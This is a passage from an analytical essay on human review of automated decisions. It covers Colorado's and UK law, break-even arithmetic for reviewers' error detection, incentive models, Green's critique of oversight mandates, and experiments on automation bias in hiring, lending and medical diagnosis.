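In Britain, the worker could tell her employer about the broken scanner and ask for human intervention if she knew or suspected that the decision was solely automated. The National Law Review reports that the employer must acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days and resolve it without undue delay. The UK GDPR also allows her to claim compensation in court for damage caused by an infringement. She would have to show that she lost her job because of the missing safeguards and not because of her recorded productivity.

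Colorado's remedy is better suited to her problem, because a reviewer who must consider primary evidence might find the fault and reverse the dismissal. But if the employer ignores her request, SB 26-189 gives her no new right to sue. Before acting, the Attorney General must usually give the employer 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks a correction is possible. This doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations. An employer could therefore refuse a review, wait for a notice and then provide the review without penalty.

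Enforcement may also start late. The rules become final 20 days after publication, and they can't be published until the Attorney General issues a formal legal opinion. The AI company xAI has also challenged the Act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask for an injunction. A court order bars the Attorney General from enforcing the Act until 14 days after a ruling on that request.

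After that, the Attorney General's office intends to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, according to its cover letter, which Crenshaw quotes. A violation that results from relying on a careless manager may be neither egregious nor intentional. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act in the first fiscal year, assuming the work would require an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee.

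## When a reviewer changes outcomes: the theoretical arguments

Colorado's standard for human review is based on the assumption that people who look at the evidence themselves will reach better decisions. Whether they do depends on how many of the system's errors they fix and how many of its correct outputs they replace with wrong ones.

### Errors fixed and errors added

Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loan applications, and 50 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors fixes 30 of them. If she also wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the 950 correct refusals, she adds 19 new errors, and the bank ends up with 39 wrong decisions instead of 50. If a colleague also adds 19 errors but catches only 30 per cent of the software's mistakes, he fixes 15, and the bank ends up with 54 wrong decisions, four more than if nobody had reviewed the refusals.

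A reviewer who spoils 19 decisions has to fix 19 to break even, and 19 of 50 is 38 per cent. More generally, let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that he or she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if d × p is greater than f × (1 − p), which means that:

d > f × (1 − p) / p

The break-even rate rises quickly as the software improves. The table assumes that the reviewer still overturns 2 per cent of correct outputs.

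| System's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Correct outputs spoiled | Detection rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 2% | 20 | about 20 | 98% |
| 1% | 10 | about 20 | Impossible |

A reviewer who was useful last year may therefore do damage after a software update, even if she works exactly as before.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a legislator may not want to. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a loan that the bank should have refused, the break-even rate at a 5 per cent error rate falls from 38 to 7.6 per cent. The formula also assumes that people agree on what a mistake is. *Automation bias in the AI Act* calls this doubtful for fairness in hiring, because it is unclear whether the provider's interpretation of fairness binds the employer's overseer. If the provider and the overseer disagree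 about whether a rejection was unfair, the detection rate has no settled value.

Telling reviewers to be more critical can make decisions worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that check recommendations, uses signal detection theory to separate two properties of an overseer. Sensitivity is the ability to distinguish flawed recommendations from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting one. Suppose the better of the two bank reviewers lowered her criterion until she caught 80 per cent of the errors, while her sensitivity stayed the same. Under the standard version of the theory, she would correct 40 errors but also overturn about 68 correct refusals, or about 7 per cent of them. To catch more errors without overturning so many correct refusals, she needs greater sensitivity, which might come from seeing the applicants'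 payslips or having more time.

### What an override rate can prove

Any organisation can count overrides, but few know how many errors their reviewers catch. The better reviewer overrides 49 of the 1,000 refusals. She is right in 30 of these cases and wrong in 19, and she misses 20 of the software's errors. Her review would still look almost perfect to an organisation that counted only overrides, because her override rate of 4.9 per cent is close to the software's error rate of 5 per cent.

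A low override rate can show more if the error rate is known. Suppose a reviewer overrides six of 1,000 outputs, or 0.6 per cent. If the system errs in 50 of the 1,000, he catches at most six errors, or 12 per cent. If it errs in five, he could catch every error and make only one needless change. The share of errors he catches cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, but it could be zero, because every override could be wrong.

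*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". This is true only over enough cases. If the error rate is 0.5 per cent, a batch of 100 outputs has a 61 per cent chance of containing no errors, so a reviewer who changes nothing may be right. If the error rate is 5 per cent, that chance falls below 1 per cent. The paper also recommends planting known faults to measure directly how often reviewers catch them, much like a test of a hiring tool with deliberately wrong rankings.

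*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reviewing cases qualitatively as well as measuring override rates, because even a high rate can be misleading. Yet Green reports that guidance from European and British data protection authorities treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that decisions are solely automated. A bank might respond by setting a quota for overrides. A reviewer who met it by overturning 50 of the 1,000 refusals at random would, on average, fix two or three errors and reverse 47 or 48 correct decisions.

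### Why agreeing is easier

Besides taking longer than confirming, an override exposes the clerk to more blame. She takes all the blame for a mistaken override, but if she confirms a mistaken refusal, some of the blame falls on the software, its vendor and the manager who bought it.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this as an extra penalty when a person errs by departing from the recommendation. Suppose the clerk's penalty for a wrong decision is one unit if she followed the software and four if she overrode it. She will then override only if she is more than 80 per cent sure that the software is wrong. If she is 70 per cent sure, the expected penalty is 0.7 for confirming and 1.2 for overriding, so she confirms a refusal that she believes is probably a mistake. In a variant of the model, any departure carries a penalty, even a correct one.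 A rule that requires a written justification only for overrides would have this effect.

More reliable software weakens the incentive to check it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a trade-off for firms in which workers put in less effort as the AI becomes more accurate. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a similar result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as errors become rare.

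*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends this result to every payment scheme that depends only on the accuracy of the final decisions. In its model, the employer cannot observe the reviewer's effort. The reviewer would rather avoid effort, and it makes a difference only when the system has erred. If she is rewarded for each correct final decision, then under a simple cost function that the paper uses for illustration, getting her to catch half the errors takes 10 units per decision when the system errs in 5 per cent of cases and 100 units when it errs in 0.5 per cent. More elaborate schemes can at best slow the growth in the reward as errors become rarer.

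As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one they correct. If 5 per cent of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is 10 units, the same reviewer catches half of all errors, however rare the real ones are. The bonuses cost the employer an average of 0.25 units per case.

However, the paper's model assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct output. In a yes-or-no decision, a clerk could collect every bonus by reversing every output, so the employer would also have to penalise wrongful overrides. Planting false refusals in live applications could harm applicants if a clerk missed one. The paper's other suggestion, to reuse past errors that people have already corrected, would be safer for loans or benefits.

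Bonuses don't help if the clerk has no time to read the files. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which deals with human review of AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, proposes limiting the material that enters review to what reviewers can handle. For the bank, this could mean processing fewer applications or hiring more clerks.

### Whether organisations benefit from capable reviewers

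An organisation has little commercial reason to pay for good reviewers if its customers can't tell them from bad ones. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, published in September 2026 by Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models one way a provider of AI-assisted services could prove that capable people are responsible for its work. The provider could promise customers a payment if the work fails. The payment would have to exceed the loss because customers cannot always prove a failure. If they can prove half of all failures, the provider must promise at least twice the loss to compensate them fully on average. But a court may regard such a large sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

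The model makes three main assumptions:

- A court enforces the full sum if it recognises the provider's human fallback as a legitimate interest, and otherwise awards only the actual loss.
- It recognises that interest only if promises of this kind would really distinguish capable providers from the rest, given what the market expects courts to enforce.
- Cases differ in how easily customers can prove a failure and in how far the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it share the same underlying model.

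Under these assumptions, expectations tend to confirm themselves. Let m be the multiple of the actual loss that the market expects courts to enforce. The next value of m is 1 + λF(m), where λ is the largest supplement courts would allow and F(m) is the share of cases in which the promise works as proof. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England. If everyone expects courts to award only the actual loss, no promise works as proof, courts see no interest to protect, and m stays at 1. If everyone expects four times the loss, the promise works in every case and m stays at 4. The tipping point between these outcomes is 1.77.

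The model is about contracts, and a refused loan applicant has no such contract with the bank's software supplier. The model also doesn't include reviewers who spoil correct outputs. Bauer acknowledges that no decided case supports his assumption about when courts recognise the interest, and he calibrated his figures instead of estimating them from data. He also argues more generally that organisations are likely to let a capability decline if nobody can verify it or pays for it, which is plausible without the mathematics. A mandate gives them a legal reason to maintain the capability, but only if the authorities test the reviewers, for example with planted errors.

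### Green's argument against mandates

Green doubts that better incentives or training would be enough. His argument about government algorithms has five steps:

1. Governments allow algorithms in consequential decisions on condition that people oversee them. Besides rules on solely automated decisions and meaningful input, his survey of 41 policy documents found 14 that emphasise the decision-maker's discretion.
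2. This condition protects people only if overseers can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. Most research suggests that they cannot do this reliably, even with training or explanations of the output.
4. Mandates nevertheless make flawed systems appear safe, and they shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.
5. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as their main protection against harmful algorithms.

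The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is empirical, and Green mentions at least one exception. An evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. Green also calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight.

Green also has a theoretical reason for pessimism. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own. But a reviewer can improve outcomes without predicting better than the system overall. A clerk may be worse than the algorithm at assessing 1,000 strangers but still recognise from one applicant's payslips that a loss of income was temporary. If the algorithm is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the clerk wrongly overrides 2 per cent of its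 correct decisions, the clerk must catch more than 38 per cent of the errors to reduce the total. Green would probably reply that the score also changes how much weight people give to the other facts.

Green's criticism of contradictory aims is harder to answer. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the risk score. Green objects that a score can't improve decisions without changing some of them. A mandate meant to provide both the algorithm's consistency and the official's discretion doesn't specify when the official should prefer one over the other.

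The evidence that mandates legitimise bad systems is weaker. Green cites the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision but called it a mere "second opinion" when criticised. This shows that officials use human review as a defence, but not that they would otherwise have given up the algorithm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) builds on Green and compares claims of human oversight to greenwashing. It points to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could have gained from claiming a "human in the loop" without saying what that person did.

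Green also argues that even if reviewers caught every error, a use of facial recognition that is unjust in itself would remain unjust, and that better oversight would make the system harder to oppose.

### Institutional oversight

Green would still allow human review, but he wants an agency to justify the whole arrangement in two stages before it starts using an algorithm.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate at all. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and whether tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy:

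| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or solely human decisions | Solely human decisions |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or solely automated decisions | Mainly or solely human decisions |

In the two mixed cases, the top left and bottom right of the table, the agency may use an algorithm only to the extent that rigorous research shows it helps, and must also show that people can oversee it. Green suggests experiments first with laypeople and then with the officials who will use the system, followed by monitoring once it is in operation.

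In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. His model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

This proposal puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the algorithm, and the break-even formula shows what it would have to prove. An employment service could run a trial to measure how often its own advisers detect errors and how often they wrongly override the algorithm, then abandon review if it made decisions worse. But the proposal shares a weakness that Green attributes to mandates. A council can approve a flawed system because of a reassuring report, and its vote would give that system more legitimacy than a clerk's signature does. Advance approval also doesn't help a person whose case is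 later decided wrongly, unless someone can reconsider the case.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having little control over it. This protects the system and the people who designed it from blame.

Green describes a case of this kind in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three technology companies involved blamed the officers for how they had used the system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and his commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If 96 of every 100 matches were wrong, officers who caught 90 per cent of the errors would still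 let nearly ten through, more than twice the four correct matches. The officers could have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to use such an inaccurate system.

One way to judge whether blame is fair is to compare it with what the person could contribute. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses signal detection theory to calculate a person's responsibility when a classifier assists with the decision, taking into account how well each can tell signals from noise. A clerk who has only a score and two buttons can contribute almost nothing to the decision, so blaming the clerk for the result would be hard to justify.

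Unclear instructions make this worse. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often put a person into an automated process without making the person's role clear. Someone who has to correct errors needs evidence and time, someone who has to hear complaints needs to talk to the people affected, and someone who has to answer for the system needs the power to change or stop it. A bank that gives one clerk all three jobs without these resources can still blame the clerk for failing at any of them.

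### Which arguments for mandates survive

The arithmetic directly refutes only one argument for mandates, that reviewers reduce errors, and only when their detection rate is below the break-even point. Defenders can accept that many reviewers are mediocre and still appeal to respect, accountability, the cost of review and the right to a hearing.

The argument from respect is that a person can consider an applicant's reasons and recognise that a rule doesn't fit her circumstances. Green accepts much of this, and cites the argument that individual justice requires human judgement in decisions that call for ethical and contextual analysis, and research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising. The weaker of the two bank reviewers, who catches 30 per cent of errors, may still read every file with care. But his involvement leads to four extra wrong decisions in 1,000, which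 affect both the applicants and the bank. Defenders may think respect justifies these errors, though the applicants harmed by them might disagree. If he reads nothing, applicants receive no respect, and a letter claiming that he reviewed the application is misleading.

Accountability is a good reason to have an identifiable person in charge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an Indian ration shop that relied on the Aadhaar identity system, where no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for denying someone food. This argument applies regardless of how many errors a reviewer catches, but only if the named person has control. It is therefore a stronger argument for naming the manager who can change or withdraw the system than for naming a clerk, who might only become a moral crumple zone, blamed for outcomes they had little power to change.

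A mandate can also discourage careless automation by making it more expensive. If a company has to spend ten minutes on each of 100,000 decisions, it needs almost 16,700 hours of work, or roughly ten full-time employees for a year. This may persuade it to automate fewer decisions, even if its reviewers never find an error. If each review takes five seconds, the total is 139 hours, less than a month's work for one person, which is little deterrent. Reviews that help nobody also waste money. Requiring companies to test their systems, as Green wants agencies to do, would cost money too, but it would produce useful information.

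The argument for a right to a hearing holds up best, because a hearing can improve the review itself. An applicant who contests a refusal can explain her change of jobs and supply her payslips. People with good grounds are also probably more likely to complain, so a larger share of the refusals the reviewer sees will be wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 refused applicants ask for a review, including 30 of the 50 whom the bank wrongly refused. The weaker reviewer still catches only 30 per cent of errors and overturns 2 per cent of correct refusals. He now fixes nine decisions and spoils one or two, whereas he spoiled more than he fixed when he reviewed all 1,000.

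This does not help the other 20 wrongly refused applicants. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns against judging an objection process by the number of cases it receives, because people may not know about it or may fear that complaining will harm them. The bank could reach more of these applicants by stating in every refusal letter which facts counted most against the applicant and how to correct any errors.

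## Experiments on whether people follow wrong algorithmic advice

An organisation seldom knows how many of a system's errors its reviewers catch or how many correct outputs they wrongly change. Experimenters can measure this more easily, because they control the advice and can compare people who see it with people who don't. Their results differ widely. In an American hiring experiment, participants' choices matched strongly biased recommendations in roughly nine cases out of ten. In a European experiment, professionals followed even the clearest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

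### An American experiment with biased hiring suggestions

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online in the United States. Probably few were professional recruiters, though many had some hiring experience. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs for a job and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates had work histories that other people had rated about equally good. Two of them were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth candidate's CV was for a different occupation, so anyone who chose him was probably not paying attention.

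Each participant did this four times, first without recommendations and then with three sets of recommendations in random order. The neutral set recommended one white and one non-white candidate. The severely biased set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. In the moderately biased set, the recommendations favoured one group about as often as three real language models had favoured white candidates in an earlier test. The researchers simulated the recommendations so they could control the bias.

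Participants who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants chose two white candidates, according to the researchers' statistical model.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 75% | 70% |
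| Severely favouring white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favouring non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favouring non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

For high-status jobs, severe bias moved the result by about 40 percentage points in either direction. With moderate bias, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the recommendations did. Severe bias had a clear effect in every comparison with the neutral set or with no recommendations, but a few of the comparisons for moderate bias were not statistically significant.

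The system's recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. When the recommendations were severely biased in favour of non-white candidates, these participants' preference for white candidates in high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from an exploratory analysis of smaller groups.

The title of the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) fairly summarizes these results, but the results do not show that people accept plainly bad advice. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who used the recommendations to break a tie chose people as good as the others. Recommending the unqualified candidate would have better tested whether participants noticed a mistake, but the system never did this.

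Still, the experiment shows a serious problem with reviewing decisions one at a time. An employer can discriminate by repeatedly preferring one group among similar candidates, even if each choice is defensible. A recruiter who checks a single shortlist will miss this bias, because it is visible only across many shortlists.

### European professionals who mostly ignored the advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. They ran the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Little depended on the professionals' decisions, but the applicants were real people, from a group of 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a lending game. In the game, each received a loan of 100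 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

The human resources professionals had to hire people who would solve many sums, and the bankers had to lend to people who would repay a lot. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professional's pay depended on how well one of the chosen applicants had done.

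The conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the three groups. In the comparison group, 460 professionals decided without AI. Another 477 saw grades from a "generic" system, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The other 474 saw grades from a "fair" system that left out those two characteristics. The instructions told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

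Even when a system graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one, which is the finding that EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, emphasises. Without the 55 per cent figure, a reader might take that finding to mean that professionals deferred to both systems.

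Ignoring the advice was costly. The table shows what the chosen applicants achieved, and what the applicants recommended by the system would have achieved.

| Task and system | Chosen without AI | Chosen with AI | Recommended by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid, generic system | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Units repaid, fair system | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Correct sums, generic system | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
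| Correct sums, fair system | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals did no better with AI than without it, and those without it did about as well as random choice. The last column may overstate how well the systems perform, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test them on. The difference is also small for hiring with the fair system, where always following its advice would have gained little more than one sum.

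These professionals did not simply accept the system's recommendations, but that did not make them good reviewers. Suppose a system is right about 80 of 100 pairs, and a reviewer follows 55 per cent of its recommendations whether they are right or wrong. She avoids nine of the 20 mistakes, a detection rate of 45 per cent, but she also rejects 36 of the 80 correct recommendations. She therefore makes 47 wrong choices, compared with 20 if she had always followed the system.

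Low adherence did not prevent discrimination either. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the generic system, they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair system reduced the gender bias but not the nationality bias. A system can reverse a bias even if people usually ignore it. If the professionals chose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman without AI, and in 47 with it, the system would have reversed the bias by changing only five choices.

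Wrong advice is also harder to identify here than in a medical diagnosis. The generic system discriminated, but following it would have earned more than following the fair one. The professionals were paid for the applicants' performance, not for treating them equally. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An employer that wants reviewers to correct a profitable bias therefore has to tell them that this is part of the job.

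### What the 45.5 per cent in the knee study measures

In medicine, it is often possible to tell afterwards which recommendations were wrong. The 45.5 per cent figure that *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites against Article 14 comes from *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023). In this randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians read knee MRI scans both with and without AI, so each served as their own comparison.

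The AI improved the clinicians' diagnostic performance overall, but automation bias affected them at every level of expertise. The 45.5 per cent figure is a share of the mistakes they made with AI, so it does not measure how often they deferred to it or how many of its wrong recommendations they followed.

| | AI is rarely wrong | AI is often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 80 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs the clinicians followed | 50 | 50 |
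| Wrong outputs they corrected | 30 | 150 |
| Correct outputs they wrongly rejected | 60 | 60 |
| Clinicians' mistakes in total | 110 | 110 |
| Share of mistakes from following the AI | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Share of wrong outputs they followed | 62.5% | 25% |

In both sets, the clinicians made 110 mistakes, 50 of them because they followed a wrong output. In the set on the left, they followed most of the AI's wrong outputs and made 30 more mistakes than the 80 the AI would have made alone. In the set on the right, they corrected most of the wrong outputs, which helped reduce the number of mistakes from 200 to 110.

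A useful AI can increase the share of mistakes that come from automation bias. If it prevents many mistakes that clinicians would have made alone, the mistakes it causes will make up a larger share of those that remain. To judge a reviewer, we therefore need to know how many of the AI's outputs were wrong and how many correct ones the reviewer rejected, as well as the final mistakes. When a clinician and the AI make the same mistake, the AI may not have caused it, since the clinician might have made it alone. Comparing clinicians' diagnoses with those made without AI helps to separate these cases.

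Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of systematically wrong advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, they showed 572 American clinicians nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard AI model improved the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, while a systematically biased one reduced it.

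Across these two studies, clinicians benefited from good advice and suffered from bad advice because they took it seriously. Simply telling clinicians to trust AI less would therefore be a mistake, since one who ignored every recommendation would have avoided the harm from the biased model but also lost the benefit of the standard one.

### Selective adherence and distrust

The best-known evidence that people do not generally defer to algorithms comes from three experiments in the Netherlands, published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023. Participants received equivalent predictions from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave reason to doubt them. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this and also found that people were more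 likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, a pattern called selective adherence. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants again showed no special deference to the algorithm, but they did not show selective adherence either. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment was not designed to test it, and civil servants may also differ from the general public in other ways.

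These results are less reassuring for mandates than they seem. If 70 of 100 people follow a wrong prediction from an algorithm and 70 of another 100 follow the same prediction from an expert, the comparison shows no special deference to algorithms, but 70 people in each group have still made the mistake. A refused applicant needs a reviewer who notices the error, and she is no better off if the reviewer would have believed a human colleague just as readily.

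Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) similarly concluded that officials who deal directly with the public trust AI recommendations, in the words of the article's title, "if they confirm their professional judgment". This may be sensible when that judgment rests on experience, because a recommendation that contradicts strong evidence deserves more suspicion. But it also lets prejudice influence decisions, since an official who expects members of a certain group to cheat will readily believe a recommendation against one of them.

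Gaudeul and colleagues conclude from their European results that professionals overrode the fair system to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic one more often when it shared their preferences. But they found that these preferences affected choices equally with the fair system, with the generic system and without AI. A manager who prefers men will agree more often with a system that favours men, even if he never looks at its grades, so agreement alone cannot show that he used the system to support his prejudice.

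They also call the low rate of adherence algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms even when they perform well. The professionals did make too little use of advice that would have earned them money. But the experiment had no group with a human adviser, so the professionals may have preferred their own judgment to anyone else's. Gaudeul and colleagues also report that the professionals gave both systems reasonably positive ratings for fairness and accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with strong distrust.

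### Earlier experiments and the 2024 meta-analysis

Research on this problem began with machines that monitor other machines. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid did worse on a monitoring task than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted the aid.

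This experiment isolates automation bias much better than the recent hiring experiments do, because the participants had correct information in front of them, so following the aid was clearly a mistake. But reading an instrument is easier than predicting whether someone will repay a loan, and a credit clerk has no source of information that is always right.

In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They could not judge the accuracy of their own predictions or of the score, and seeing the score increased the risk they predicted for Black defendants more than for white ones.

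In a later online experiment by Biermann and colleagues, participants were also unable to identify and improve incorrect recommendations (cited in Walter 2023, a policy brief on human oversight). Such results challenge the AI Act's assumption that a person who can override a system will know when to do so. They are weaker evidence about reviewers who have payslips or medical records that the system did not have.

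In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people and AI working together. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (effect size −0.23). In *Humanwashing*, Wilson and colleagues (not the Wilson who ran the hiring experiment) report that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination also lost performance where the AI was better than the person and gained where the AI was not.

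A result counts as a loss in the meta-analysis if the human and the software together do worse than the better of the two alone. If a bank clerk decides 70 per cent of cases correctly, the software 90 per cent and both together 85 per cent, that is a loss, even though the bank has improved on the clerk alone. For a bank that would otherwise let the software decide, the relevant change is the fall from 90 to 85 per cent.

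*Humanwashing* concludes from these results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. This does not follow from the comparison alone. Suppose the software's accuracy improves from 70 to 95 per cent, and the accuracy of the software and clerk together rises from 78 to 88 per cent. The clerk used to add eight points and now takes away seven, but applicants still receive more correct decisions than before. The meta-analysis supports the narrower conclusion that the better a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. This agrees with the break-even formula.

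### Why some people follow and others do not

Expertise explains less of the difference than one might expect. The Americans who followed the hiring suggestions were mostly laypeople, and the Europeans who ignored them were professionals, but hiring experience did not noticeably change how people responded within the American experiment. In the knee study, automation bias affected clinicians at every level. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research showing that experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI might still accept inconsistent recommendations.

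The European professionals may not have been experts at their task. Hiring people for a company does not teach anyone to guess how many sums a stranger can solve in five minutes, and their choices without AI were no better than chance. They may have rejected the advice because they were confident in their professional judgment, even though it was of little use for this task.

The difficulty of the task probably has a larger effect. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people over-relied on AI less often when the task was easy. In their own experiment, the four main candidates did not differ in any important way, so participants had no good reason to reject a recommendation. The European professionals chose between applicants who differed in age, education or income, so they could always find some reason to prefer the one with the lower grade.

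How participants were paid may also have mattered. The Americans received $8.65 for about 25 minutes regardless of whom they chose, and accepting the recommendations saved effort. The Europeans could earn more by choosing well, which gave them a reason to think about each pair. It should also have given them a reason to follow the system, which predicted better than they did, but they had no way of finding that out.

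In the interviews, they complained about this lack of feedback. They could not tell whether their own decisions or the system's were correct, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. But practice alone may not be enough. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes its authors' experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds.

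Real organisations often provide even less useful feedback, since a bank learns which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid. After five years, a clerk may have seen several loans she approved against the software's advice default, but none of the software's wrongful refusals, so she could reasonably overestimate the software.

The second Dutch experiment suggests that prior beliefs matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, but their influence varied between experiments. Without recommendations, the American participants favoured neither white nor non-white candidates. A test of their unconscious associations between race and status did not predict how they responded to the biased advice. Most of the bias in their choices seems to have come from the recommendations. In the European experiment, participants already had their own preferences, and the system's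 bias added to them.

### Limits of laboratory evidence

Participants in these experiments lose a few euros at most by rejecting a recommendation, whereas a clerk may take the blame for a mistaken override. This would make people override more freely in an experiment than at work. But some real reviewers may take more care than participants do, because they might have to face an applicant who lost a job through their carelessness.

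The experiments also leave out most of the pressure of an ordinary working day. The researchers in the American study set a four-minute limit, about a minute for each qualified candidate, to resemble real CV screening. But each participant did this only four times, while a recruiter may have 300 applications and a daily quota. A single session also cannot show how years with the same system might change what a reviewer notices.

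Another important limitation is that the European researchers deliberately trained their systems only on characteristics that the professionals could also see. This made the comparison fair, but it removed the most promising reason for having a reviewer, which is that the reviewer may have information the software lacks. In the loan example at the beginning, the clerk could have corrected the software by reading the applicant's payslips. The European professionals had no payslips and could not talk to applicants. They said in interviews that their strength was judging individual circumstances, but the experiment could not test this.

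Errors are also more frequent in experiments than in practice, because researchers would otherwise need thousands of participants to measure how often people catch them. If a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a participant makes 12 decisions, there is a 54 per cent chance that the participant sees no errors. The higher error rate may make participants suspicious sooner than a clerk who has confirmed 200 correct outputs in a row, in which case the experiment will overestimate how many errors the clerk would catch.

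Experiments with real applicants would avoid some of these problems, but they are hard to arrange. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* quotes Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the American study, saying that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns. Employers could run the experiments themselves because they already have the applications and the reviewers, but they might not want to find out how many wrong recommendations their staff accepted.

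## Experiments on making reviewers more critical

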